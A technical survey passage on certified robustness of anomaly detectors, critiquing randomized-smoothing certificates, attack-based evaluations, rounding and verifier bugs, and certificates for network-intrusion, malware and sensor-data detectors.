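An ordinary classifier with the same denoiser reached 82.3%, so the jump in certified classification accuracy comes almost entirely from the denoiser. This certified accuracy counts every correctly classified image with a certified radius above zero, however small, so it mainly shows that the classifier still works on noisy images. The certified $\ell_\infty$ AUC stays the same because its proof uses only the discriminator. The gain in AUC under attack was smaller when Franco and colleagues retrained all the detectors with the same network design, with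 DISTRO at 0.717 and ProoD at 0.646.

The last row of the table would be the most impressive if it meant what its name suggests. For an image whose top class has a smoothed confidence $p$ above one half, Franco and colleagues prove that the attacked confidence is at most

$$p+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

within the image's own radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The bound itself is correct, although it exceeds 1 and says nothing once $p$ is above about 0.66. The problem lies in how the researchers turn it into an AUC. They compare the upper bound of each outlier with the upper bound of each normal image. Suppose an outlier has $p=0.60$ and a normal image has $p=0.64$. Their bounds are 0.80 and 0.93, so the comparison counts as a guaranteed success. But as far as the proof shows, an attack could raise the outlier's confidence to 0.80, well above the normal image's actual 0.64.

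Images with $p$ of one half or less have no bound and receive a score of zero. This is the best possible score for an outlier, although nothing has been proved about the image. The bound also rises steadily with $p$, so it ranks the images in the same order as their smoothed confidence without an attack, apart from the ties at zero. The "guaranteed" AUC computed from this ranking is therefore not a lower limit on the AUC at any fixed attack size. It is especially misleading for the detector ATOM, which has a certified classification accuracy of zero because slight noise makes it treat normal images as foreign. ATOM's "guaranteed" AUC is still 0.972, higher than DISTRO's.

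Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, the formula for averages gives an outlier an upper limit of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$ at a fixed radius $r$. For example, an outlier with $p=0.30$ would have a limit of 0.49 at $r=0.5\sigma$. A valid version would compare this limit with the normal images' actual smoothed confidence, as GOOD and ProoD do with their interval bounds, and allow for sampling error in both.

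### What the copies cost

With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor. Certifying 10,000 payments at 15 seconds each would take almost two days. Deciding without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 100 copies. A bank could therefore run a smoothed detector on live traffic and certify only a sample of its decisions.

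Operators who know what radius they need can reduce sampling by using stronger noise. A radius of 0.1 takes at least 301 copies with $\sigma=0.05$ but only 19 with $\sigma=0.2$. However, stronger noise is also what ruined the detection of damaged bottles. *RRISE* (2026) lists two other ways to reduce sampling without giving up the certificate, which are to use fewer copies on easy inputs and more on ambiguous ones, and to reuse results from related classifiers. RRISE itself uses a surrogate to estimate the radius, which suits systems that must respond quickly, but an estimated radius is weaker evidence than a proved one.

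*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy from improved estimates, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* constructs tighter confidence intervals by grouping the classes. These methods do not raise the ceiling on the vote-based radius for a detector with only two possible decisions, because there are no further classes to group and the Clopper-Pearson limit is already the best possible when all copies agree.

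*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces computation the most. It does the heavy sampling once, with 20,000 copies in a calibration stage, and then runs the network only once per input. However, the guarantee becomes marginal, which means it limits the average error rate over inputs but no longer applies to each one. This could suit an image classifier whose future inputs resemble the calibration set, but it suits rare anomalies poorly. In the card-fraud example with 20 frauds among 10,000 payments, a marginal error rate of 1% would allow 100 false certificates, which could include all 20 frauds.

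### When the detector abstains

A smoothed detector abstains when the vote among noisy copies of the input is too close. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which gives a decision without a certified radius, requires at least 67 of 100 copies, or 553 of 1,000, to agree in a two-way vote at an error level of 0.001. On ImageNet, their classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

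More copies solve the problem for ordinary inputs but not for attacked ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can choose a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The certificate remains true because the majority has not changed, but the detector can no longer determine which class has the majority, so it abstains. The operator of an anomaly detector must then decide how to treat abstentions. Counting them as normal lets the adversary evade detection, while counting them as alarms lets the adversary flood the staff with cases to check.

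Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority keeps a safe margin. By the formula from the proof, the radius must shrink by $0.25\sigma$ to keep the winning share at 60% or more. With 1,000 copies, the chance of an abstention is then about 0.1%, so this modest reduction removes most of the adversary's opportunity to force one.

Another approach discards the noisy copies on which the classifier has low confidence and counts votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audited one such method, AuditVotes, and found that its certificate computes the radius from the winning class's share of the retained copies, although the proof applies to its share of all copies. An attack can change which copies are retained as well as how they vote. Suppose 30% of all copies pass the filter, with 29% voting for an alarm and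 1% against. The alarm's share of the retained copies is 96.7%, which would give a radius of $1.83\sigma$. A sound calculation bounds how far an attack can lower the 29% and raise the 1%, and gives $0.89\sigma$. The audit also provides valid ways to recompute the certificates from a finite number of copies.

An operator can also change the share of votes that triggers an alarm. If 10% of the copies are enough, every anomaly's radius against evasion grows by $1.28\sigma$, and every normal input's radius against false alarms shrinks by the same amount. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a required share of only 0.0046% for a detector of unsafe inputs. The paper calls the guarantee conservative, because the certificate fails only if almost no noisy copy still counts as unsafe. But the guarantee protects an operator only if the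 detector raises an alarm at that share. To pass an input as safe with 99% confidence, the detector would then need about 100,000 noisy copies without a single alarm.

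## What attack experiments can and cannot show

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that a particular search, run from certain starting points for a certain time, found no harmful change.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built classifiers that show how much an attack can miss. They trained each network to resist attacks but also to misclassify a chosen point near the edge of the perturbation set for each of ten random inputs. They then attacked these inputs with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. They kept only the planted errors that every attack missed, which left 206 errors in 26 networks. An ordinary attack test would therefore count all 206 inputs as robust, although each can be perturbed to cause a misclassification.

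The networks are small, with 10 to 75 numbers per input. In the two that the researchers examined more closely, the errors lay so close to the boundary between the classes that changing each input number by less than 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, was on average enough to restore the correct decision. Zhou and colleagues hid these errors on purpose, so we can't infer from this result how often attacks miss weaknesses in ordinary networks.

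### Flat scores can stop an attack

Projected gradient descent follows the slope of the detector's score. If the score is flat around the starting point, the attack does not move, even if a nearby input would fool the detector.

Suppose a detector gives readings between 5.8 and 6 a score of 2, gives all other readings a score of 4, and flags scores above 3. The adversary may change an anomaly at 5 by up to 1. Adding 0.9 hides the anomaly, but an attack that starts at 5 never finds that change. A random start between 4 and 6 has a one in ten chance of landing between 5.8 and 6, so five restarts succeed 41% of the time and fifty almost always do. Restarts help much less when inputs contain many numbers. If hiding the anomaly required each of 25 numbers to be in the upper half of its range, only about one random start in 34 million would meet that condition.

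When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested GOOD, their detector with proved limits on confidence around outliers, they found regions where its output was flat. GOOD is trained to give flat, low confidence around outliers, but its output is also flat wherever all the sums in one layer are negative, because ReLU turns them all into zeros. A slope of zero may therefore mean that the detector is robust or only that the attack is stuck.

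Their test therefore combined several attacks. The main one was Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The researchers changed its goal from causing a misclassification to raising the confidence on outliers, since high confidence evades this detector. They ran it for 500 steps with five restarts on 1,000 images from each test set. On MNIST, where each pixel value can change by up to 0.3, a large random starting change often moved the image into a flat region, so they started close to the original image and ran another attack from a higher-contrast version. They also used transfer attacks, which start from altered images that worked well against other networks. For each outlier, they kept the highest confidence that any attack reached.

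The transfer attacks changed some results considerably. CEDA, a training method very similar to Outlier Exposure, appeared much more robust without them. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that some of the AUCs they measured under attack may still be too high.

### Attacked and certified AUC as the ends of an interval

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, CIFAR-100 as the outliers and changes of up to 0.01 to each pixel value, the lower (certified) and upper (attacked) limits on the worst-case AUC were:

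| Detector | Clean AUC | Certified AUC | Attacked AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.843 | 0 | 0.130 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.924 | 0 | 0.110 |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0 | 0.745 |
| GOOD<sub>80</sub> | 0.856 | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 0.700 | 0.542 | 0.547 |

ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training) trains the network on attacked outliers but computes no bounds. All the attacks perturbed outliers, so the table covers only evasion.

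Outlier Exposure has the best clean AUC, but its worst-case AUC is at most 0.110. GOOD<sub>80</sub> has a worst-case AUC of at least 0.423, so it is more robust than Outlier Exposure whatever other attacks exist. The bounds don't show whether ACET is more robust than GOOD<sub>80</sub>, because ACET's worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745, a range that contains the whole interval for GOOD<sub>80</sub>. An operator who needs a guarantee has to choose GOOD, but one who is content with strong attack tests might reasonably prefer ACET.

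ACET and Outlier Exposure both have a certified AUC of zero, although their AUCs under attack differ by more than 60 points. This is because interval bounds are very loose for networks that weren't trained with them. The proven upper bound on each outlier's confidence therefore exceeds the actual confidence on every normal image, so the bounds cannot guarantee any correct ranking. When the normal images are MNIST digits and the outliers are random noise, Outlier Exposure has an attacked AUC of 1.000 and a certified AUC of zero, so its true worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

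A detector can also get a certified score of zero because its guarantee uses the wrong measure of distance. CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), an earlier detector, bases its guarantees on a distance fitted to the training data. To cover every change allowed under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to enlarge the region covered by CCU's guarantee so much that its confidence bounds became useless, even for random noise. They attribute this failure to the mismatch between the two distances.

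Ties can also inflate a certified AUC, because the usual formula counts each tie as half a success. If the only proven upper bound on the network's confidence is 100% for every outlier, and the network is also 100% confident on most normal images, the certified AUC would be close to 0.5, even though a 100% bound guarantees nothing. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend counting ties as failures, and report that this does not change their own figures.

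The two ends of each interval come from slightly different data, because the attacks used 1,000 images per collection and the certificates used full test sets. An AUC near 0.5 from 1,000 normal images and 1,000 outliers has a standard error of about 1.3 points (on a scale of 100). This error matters little for GOOD<sub>80</sub>, whose interval is 5.9 points wide, but it is larger than the half-point interval for GOOD<sub>100</sub>.

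### Attacking the score in both directions

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested detectors that earlier papers had tested with smaller changes or weaker attacks. They let each pixel value change by 8/255, about three times GOOD's limit on CIFAR-10, and aimed the attacks at the anomaly score itself. They also attacked normal images to cause false alarms. The AUCs below are for CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaged over eight collections of outliers:

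| Detector | Trained against attacks on | Clean | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, distance score | – | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, confidence score | – | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ATOM | outliers | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| OSAD | normal images | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE | both | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
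| HAT | normal images | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | both | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The two vision transformers (large pre-trained image networks) show why a test has to cover both false-alarm attacks and evasion. False-alarm attacks do the most damage when the score is based on distance from the normal data, while evasion does the most when it is based on confidence. A test of evasion alone would have made the distance score look far better than the confidence score.

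Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier detectors perform worse than chance under attack. Every earlier detector does when the adversary alters both normal and anomalous inputs, but altering both effectively doubles the adversary's range. The researchers themselves consider it more realistic to attack one group at a time, and under those attacks OSAD, ALOE and HAT are weak but still better than chance.

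Earlier tests of OSAD attacked its classifier instead of its anomaly score. Such an attack lowers OSAD's AUC only from 0.827 to 0.813, because changing the predicted class need not change how anomalous an image looks. An attack on the score lowers the AUC to 0.544.

ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) is the researchers' own detector. They attacked it with 100 steps and most of the others with only 10, each from one random start. The weaker attack favours the older detectors, so the finding that they are vulnerable holds. ATD's figures are upper limits. Its AUC with both groups attacked was 0.693, and AutoAttack reduced this only to 0.688. Steps beyond 50 also made little difference, so ATD probably has no easily found weakness. But it has no certificate, and a single random start is a weak test given what Bitterwolf and colleagues found about flat regions.

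Transfer attacks alone would have made ATD look more robust than it is. Images altered to fool seven other detectors lowered its AUC to between 0.865 and 0.928 when both groups were attacked, while direct attacks lowered it to 0.693. Transfer attacks are a useful addition when direct attacks stop making progress, but a poor replacement for them.

### Auditing a certificate

Attacks can test a certificate, which guarantees that no perturbation within the certified radius changes the detector's decision. An audit searches around each certified input for a perturbation that breaks this guarantee. Finding one disproves a deterministic certificate and points to a mistake in the proof, the program or the arithmetic. The audit has to attack the certified detector itself and measure perturbations in the same norm as the certificate. It should search hardest near the edge of the radius, where the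 allowed perturbations are largest.

With randomized smoothing, a few certificates may be false by chance. Among 500 certificates at an error level of 0.001, the chance of three or more false ones is below 1.5%, so three successful attacks would suggest an error in the method. The auditor also needs to test enough noisy copies to be sure that the smoothed decision has changed. If 60% of all possible copies trigger an alarm, fewer than half of the copies in a sample of 20 will do so 13% of the time.

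*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, from July 2026, includes a comparison between certificates and attacks that falls well short of such an audit. The attacks were made against a different model, based on decision trees, and then transferred to the smoothed language model, which voted over 20 noisy copies. The attack limit applies to each feature that the adversary controls, while the certificates use the same number as an $\ell_2$ radius:

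| Dataset | Limit | Initially correct inputs that withstood the attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 100.0% | 70.0% |

The attack figures are higher than the certified ones in every row, as expected of an upper limit. But they leave out inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, whereas certified accuracy counts those inputs as failures. According to the paper, this partly explains why the attack figures are higher. Its smoothed models are correct on about 79% of the CIC-IDS-2018 inputs and 88% of the HIKARI-2021 inputs. Multiplying the attack figures by these shares gives accuracies of roughly 72% for CIC-IDS-2018 and 87% to 88% for HIKARI-2021. This reduces the gaps between attacked and certified accuracy, which were 17 to 32 percentage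 points, to about 5 to 18.

The different norms are a more serious problem. A change within the per-feature limit can lie far outside the certified radius, so the certificates could have been correct even if the attacks had pushed accuracy below the certified figure. The attacks did not push it that low, which shows only that these transferred attacks were too weak to do so.

The attacks may also have missed harmful changes. On HIKARI-2021, they were less successful when the limit was tripled. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so a thorough attack should do at least as well under it. However, the difference is small and may be due to chance in the noisy copies.

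The paper interprets the large gaps as evidence that certification with 200 copies is conservative. But in the same paper, using 1,000 copies raised certified accuracy by only 0 to 4.1 points, so most of the gap must have other causes. Direct attacks on the smoothed model, kept within each input's $\ell_2$ radius, would be a much better test.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a program that computes a certified radius from this sum certifies a slightly larger radius than the proof supports. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for harmful input changes whose size fell between the true radius and the computed one.

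The researchers began with linear classifiers, where the exact certified radius is the distance to the boundary. For randomly generated classifiers with up to 100 inputs, they found a harmful change inside the computed radius about half the time. Many of these successes exploited a second rounding error, in the computed size of the change. When the researchers required the true size to be within the radius, the success rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers of handwritten digits, the highest rate fell from 23% to 0.16%.

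Their tests on neural networks used only the looser rule, under which rounding may understate the size of the change:

| Method that issued the certificate | Successful attacks on MNIST images |
|---|---|
| β-CROWN, a method used in the α,β-CROWN verifier | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, network with restricted weights | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, ordinary network | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
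| Randomized smoothing, error level 0.1% | up to 21.1% |

The rates in the first three rows come from testing the verifier at the radius where it is most likely to err. Jin and colleagues first found a change that flips the decision and then ran the verifier at exactly that size. These rates therefore don't mean that one certificate in five or six is worthless. If a bank wants protection against changes of up to 0.1, the errors matter only for payments whose true radius is just below 0.1. If the error is in the 13th decimal place, as it was for one of the digit images, there will be hardly any such payments, and certified accuracy will barely change.

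Rounding errors can become much larger, however. In a linear classifier the researchers built from very large and very small numbers, the error in the radius grew to about 1,000. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is therefore unreliable, and the researchers show that attacks can still succeed after subtracting 0.1. They instead replace each number in the calculation with an interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. The program then reports the lower end of the interval for the radius. With this method, none of the attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded.

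### Errors in the verifiers

Bugs in a verifier can produce false certificates far from the edge of the true radius. Zhou and colleagues planted 206 hidden errors to expose such bugs. A verifier that certifies any of the affected inputs is wrong, and researchers can tell this without running a second verifier.

Three well-known verifiers failed the test. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two settings, falsely certified the same ten inputs across two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages the numbers in a small moving window. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 29 inputs, ten on a network with the smooth activation function tanh and 19 on two vision transformers. Its 2024 version, which does not support those transformers, produced no false certificates, nor did a fourth verifier, PyRAT. All the verifiers passed on the plain convolutional and fully connected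 ReLU networks.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they rely on the same software library, auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers corrected this with the help of the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

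The shared library makes it less reliable to check tools by comparing their answers, as the yearly verification competition largely does. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools of 2025, is poor evidence that their answer is correct if both take their bounds from the same faulty code. Comparison also fails when no other tool can solve the task. In 2023, Marabou's results listed every task in a set of vision transformers as verified, and no other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

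The competition has since adopted planted errors. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set for 2025 in which every task has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a task as safe probably has a bug. Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark again for 2026, with an added residual network (one with connections that skip layers). Announcing that every task is unsafe makes the test easier to pass, because a tool can avoid false certifications by certifying nothing. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary inputs to prevent this. On their simplest convolutional networks, the 2024 version of Marabou certified 45% of the ordinary inputs and PyRAT 25%, so neither passed merely by refusing to certify.

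A verifier that passes the benchmark can still contain errors that these small networks don't trigger. The pooling mistake appeared only with particular window settings, and an anomaly detector may use layers or score formulas that the benchmark lacks. The detector's developers can use the same training method to plant errors in a small network with those components, then check whether their verifier falsely certifies the affected inputs.

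## Studies of network traffic, malware and sensor data

A correct certificate protects a detector only against changes inside its perturbation set. For photographs, a small limit on the change to each pixel reasonably describes an attack that nobody would notice, but attackers face different limits with other kinds of data. An intruder on a network can choose the size of outgoing packets but not the server's replies. A malware author can add thousands of bytes to a program without changing what it does. A sensor signal can keep its shape but arrive slightly late.

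### Network traffic: noise only where the attacker has control

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* certifies two language models used as intrusion detectors, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each input is a network flow (the packets that two computers exchange in one connection), summarized in 25 to 83 numbers called features. A program writes these numbers out as text, and the model classifies the flow as normal or as one of several kinds of attack.

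The paper divides the features into three groups. An attacker can set directly controllable features exactly, such as the destination port, the number of packets sent and the TCP flags, which are one-bit markers used to open, close and manage a connection. Indirectly controllable features, such as the average gap between packets in both directions, depend on both the attacker and the server. Uncontrollable features, such as the number of bytes the server sends back, depend only on the server or the network. Directly controllable features make up 14 of the 25 features in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022.

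Traffic-aware smoothing adds Gaussian noise only to the features an attacker can directly control. If the attack leaves the other features constant, the usual smoothing proof applies to the noisy features alone and gives the usual formula for the certified radius. The guarantee does not cover attacks that change the other features.

The attacker in the paper may change each of these features by up to 0.05 on a normalized scale. Because the certificates are in $\ell_2$ distance, a certificate for CIC-IDS-2018 covers this attacker if its radius is at least $0.05\sqrt{14}\approx 0.19$. The corresponding radii are 0.25 for HIKARI-2021 and 0.26 for RT-IoT2022. The results below are for noise with $\sigma=0.25$, and the last column uses these converted radii:

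| Dataset | Model | Certified accuracy at 0.05, ordinary training | Certified accuracy at 0.05, noisy training | Abstention, noisy training | Certified accuracy at converted radius, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 20.6% | 76.2% | 8% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 67.5% | 14% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 33.3% | 81.7% | 3% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
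| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3-8B | – | 4% | 78% | 3.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | – | 10% | 60% | 3.6% |

With ordinary training, both models do worse on CIC-IDS-2018 than the 25% expected from guessing among the test's four equally common classes. A small change in a number changes the text the model receives, and a model trained only on clean traffic does not give stable answers. Noisy training adds two noisy copies of each example to the training data.

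This recipe fails on RT-IoT2022, which contains traffic from many kinds of connected devices. The models abstain on most inputs, and many of their remaining decisions are wrong. With four noisy copies per example instead of two, certified accuracy at 0.05 rises to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and 69% for Qwen3-8B. But the same change lowers LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%. An operator would therefore have to tune the training for each network. Each version was trained only once, so it is unclear how much these figures vary between runs.

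### Attacks, normal flows and noise on all features

The test sets contain 40 flows from almost every class, so attacks make up 75% of the test flows for CIC-IDS-2018 and 67% for HIKARI-2021, regardless of their share of real traffic. On CIC-IDS-2018, average certified accuracy on the attack classes is 82% for LLaMA3-8B and 73% for Qwen3-8B. Because the classes have equal weight, the overall figures imply a certified specificity of only about 60% and 50%. These lower figures are more relevant to an operator worried about attacks that trigger false alarms, although with 40 flows per class they could be off by about 15 points.

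Averages also hide large differences between attack classes. On RT-IoT2022 with four noisy copies, certified accuracy ranges from 18% to 100%. The figures are too strict for anomaly detection in one respect, because they count it as a failure when the model names the wrong type of attack, even though the operator would still get an alarm.

The paper compares adding noise only to the controllable features with adding it to all features. For LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, certified accuracy is 76% with noise on the controllable features and 4% with noise on all features, mainly because the model abstains on 68% of inputs in the latter case. However, this model was trained with noise only on the controllable features. A model trained with noise on all features reaches 57% when all features are noisy, which reduces the gap from 72 points to 19.

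On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B has higher certified accuracy with noise on all features (99%) than with restricted noise (82%). The certificate is also stronger with noise on all features, because it covers changes to all 82 of them. With four noisy copies per training example, restricting the noise gives higher certified accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Restricting the noise is therefore worth testing, but it is justified only if certified accuracy improves enough to make up for the narrower guarantee.

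### What a network attacker can still do

The perturbation set leaves out some easy attacks, such as switching a TCP flag. Flags are either 0 or 1 on the paper's scale, so switching one is a change of size 1. With 200 noisy copies and $\sigma=0.25$, no certified radius can exceed 0.46, so none of the certificates in the table covers an attacker who switches a single flag. The paper calls its certificates conservative for flags because an adversary limited to 0.15 cannot switch one, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

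Stronger noise can help the guarantee cover switched flags. At $\sigma=1.00$, Qwen3-8B still has a certified accuracy of 100% on HIKARI-2021, and its median radius of 1.83 is large enough to cover three switched flags. LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 has a median radius of 0.96, which is slightly too small to cover one flag.

CIC-IDS-2018 also records the average time between packets in both directions, which the paper treats as only indirectly controllable. The certificate assumes that this average stays exactly the same, but an attacker can still influence it by sending packets more slowly.

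Certificates can also remain in place when the detector no longer works. In the paper's test, a LLaMA3-8B model trained on HIKARI-2021 classified CIC-IDS-2018 data from the three classes the datasets share. The model never abstained, but only 33.3% of its decisions were correct, which is no better than guessing. Monitoring the abstention rate alone would not reveal this failure.

### Malware: edits instead of distances

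Malware detectors need a different perturbation set because a program's bytes are codes rather than quantities. On most PC processors, byte 116 can mean "jump if two values are equal" and byte 117 "jump if they are not", so changing a byte by one can reverse the program's logic. Inserting a byte shifts every later byte, which can produce a large $\ell_2$ distance even if the program still does the same thing.

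Edit distance suits files better. It is the smallest number of bytes one must insert, delete or replace to turn one file into another. *Position* cites 2023 work by Huang and colleagues on edit-distance certificates for sequence classifiers.

Smoothing can certify a malware detector against inserted or replaced bytes if each noisy copy of a file deletes bytes at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose each byte is deleted with probability $q$, and the detector classifies a share $p$ of the copies as malware. If an attacker inserts $k$ bytes, a copy of the altered file loses all of them with probability $q^k$. It is then a noisy copy of the original file, so the share classified as malware is at least $q^kp$. A similar argument for $k$ replaced bytes gives at least $q^k-(1-p)$.

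With $q=0.99$ and $p=0.95$, the malware label keeps its majority for up to 63 inserted or 59 replaced bytes, before accounting for sampling error. Even this guarantee requires a detector that can recognize malware from about 1% of its bytes, and it does not cover an attacker who appends a thousand bytes.

Other certificates limit where the attacker makes changes instead of how many. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists one earlier detector certified against patches and appended bytes, and another, DRSM, certified against changes to a contiguous stretch of the file. A detector can get this kind of guarantee by splitting the file into windows, classifying each window separately and taking a majority vote. Overwriting a stretch no longer than one window affects at most two windows, so it cannot change the decision if malware leads by more than four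 votes. This argument covers only overwriting, because inserting bytes shifts the contents of all later windows.

### A malware certificate that does not hold

Giri and colleagues certify their own detector in feature space. They describe each Windows program by 2,381 numbers, which record properties such as how often each byte occurs and which software libraries the program uses. They divide these features into groups of about 50, then make 50 noisy copies of each program's features. For each copy, they set 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. The detector takes a majority vote over the copies, and the researchers compute an $\ell_2$ radius from the votes with the usual smoothing formula.

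The formula doesn't apply here, because it requires noise on every feature that the attacker may change. Suppose a classifier reports malware whenever one feature is zero or above 1, and a malicious file has the value 1.001. About 72% of the noisy copies keep this value, 20% set it to zero and 8% add noise to it. About half of the 8% fall below 1, so the malware share is about 96%. With 48 of 50 votes, the formula gives a certified radius of more than 0.2. But if the attacker lowers the feature by 0.002, the 72% of copies that keep the value no longer count as malware, and the file passes as harmless.

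Setting groups to zero at this rate does not provide a certificate either. An attacker who changes one group affects the 80% of copies that retain it, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. If each copy retained only 5% of the groups, changing one group could affect at most 5% of the votes.

The attack test was also too easy. The researchers rewrote malware with PyMetaEngine, which alters machine code without changing what it does. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. A large gap appeared only when the researchers also added random noise to the features. With 40% of the groups affected, recall was 84.1% for the unprotected detector and 99.6% for the smoothed one. However, the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and the noise was not designed to evade detection. The result is good evidence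 that the smoothed detector tolerates corrupted data, but weak evidence that it would catch malware written to evade it.

### Rules that hold for every input

Certified accuracy on a test set may not carry over to new malware, which changes all the time. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore prove rules that hold for every possible input. The simplest is monotonicity. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $j$, it requires

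$$x_j\le x'_j\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)\le f(x').$$

If an anomaly score is monotonically increasing in a feature, raising that feature can never lower the score. One application is detecting websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background tasks at once, and with a monotonic score, adding more tasks cannot lower a site's score.

A monotonic detector, whose score never falls when certain features increase, can protect against attackers who can add harmless content to a malicious file but cannot easily remove anything without breaking it. If these additions affect features only by increasing them, and the score is monotonic in all the affected features, every malicious file the detector catches remains caught however much the attacker adds. Certified recall against this attacker therefore equals ordinary recall. Monotonicity does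 not prevent false-alarm attacks, because adding suspicious content to a harmless file can still raise its score.

Chen and colleagues define two other rules for features that an attacker can cheaply set to any value. Stability limits how far the score can move when such features change:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le c\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of changed features and $c$ is a fixed constant. An anomaly whose score exceeds the threshold by more than $ck$ therefore stays above it. The high-confidence rule applies to inputs that the detector considers malicious with a probability of at least, say, 98%. It requires them to remain flagged whatever values the attacker gives the cheap features. These features can then still help with doubtful cases.

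To enforce a rule, the researchers use a verifier to search for a pair of inputs that violates it, such as a website with one background task that scores higher than an otherwise identical site with three. They then continue training the classifier under the constraint that this pair must obey the rule, and run the verifier again. They stop when the verifier proves that no violation exists. Such proofs are practical because the classifier consists of logical conditions that each add to the score.

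Enforcing five rules at once on a detector of Twitter spam accounts lowered recall by 5.4% and raised the false-alarm rate by 0.1%, compared with a standard model without guarantees. That seems a modest loss in performance for protection against changes of any size. However, the operator has to know which features attackers can change, and in which direction. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds an easy way to change a feature that the rules treat as hard to change.

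### Sensor data: from an $\ell_2$ certificate to time warping

Liu and colleagues certify detectors for sensor data against small shifts in time. They use percentile smoothing to obtain an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$, then convert it into a limit on the dynamic time warping distance. This distance is the smallest total difference between two series when their readings are matched in order and one reading may match several. In most of their experiments, a reading may match only readings up to four steps earlier or later. An attacker can still delay readings by more than four steps, but the matching cannot then fully realign them.

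Let $U_i$ and $L_i$ be the highest and lowest readings of the original series $x$ within four steps of time $i$. The altered reading $x'_i$ must match one of these readings. If it lies outside the range from $L_i$ to $U_i$ by an amount $v_i$, the matching therefore costs at least $v_i$ at that step. Adding up these costs gives the Keogh lower bound:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}\ \le\ \mathrm{DTW}(x,x').$$

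The altered reading can also move within the range at no cost. Let $\Delta_i$ be the larger of $U_i-x_i$ and $x_i-L_i$, so that $|x'_i-x_i|\le \Delta_i+v_i$. With $R=\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x'-x\|_2\ \le\ R+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}\ \le\ R+\mathrm{DTW}(x,x').$$

If $r$ is greater than $R$, every series within time-warping distance $r-R$ of $x$ is also within $\ell_2$ distance $r$, so the decision cannot change.

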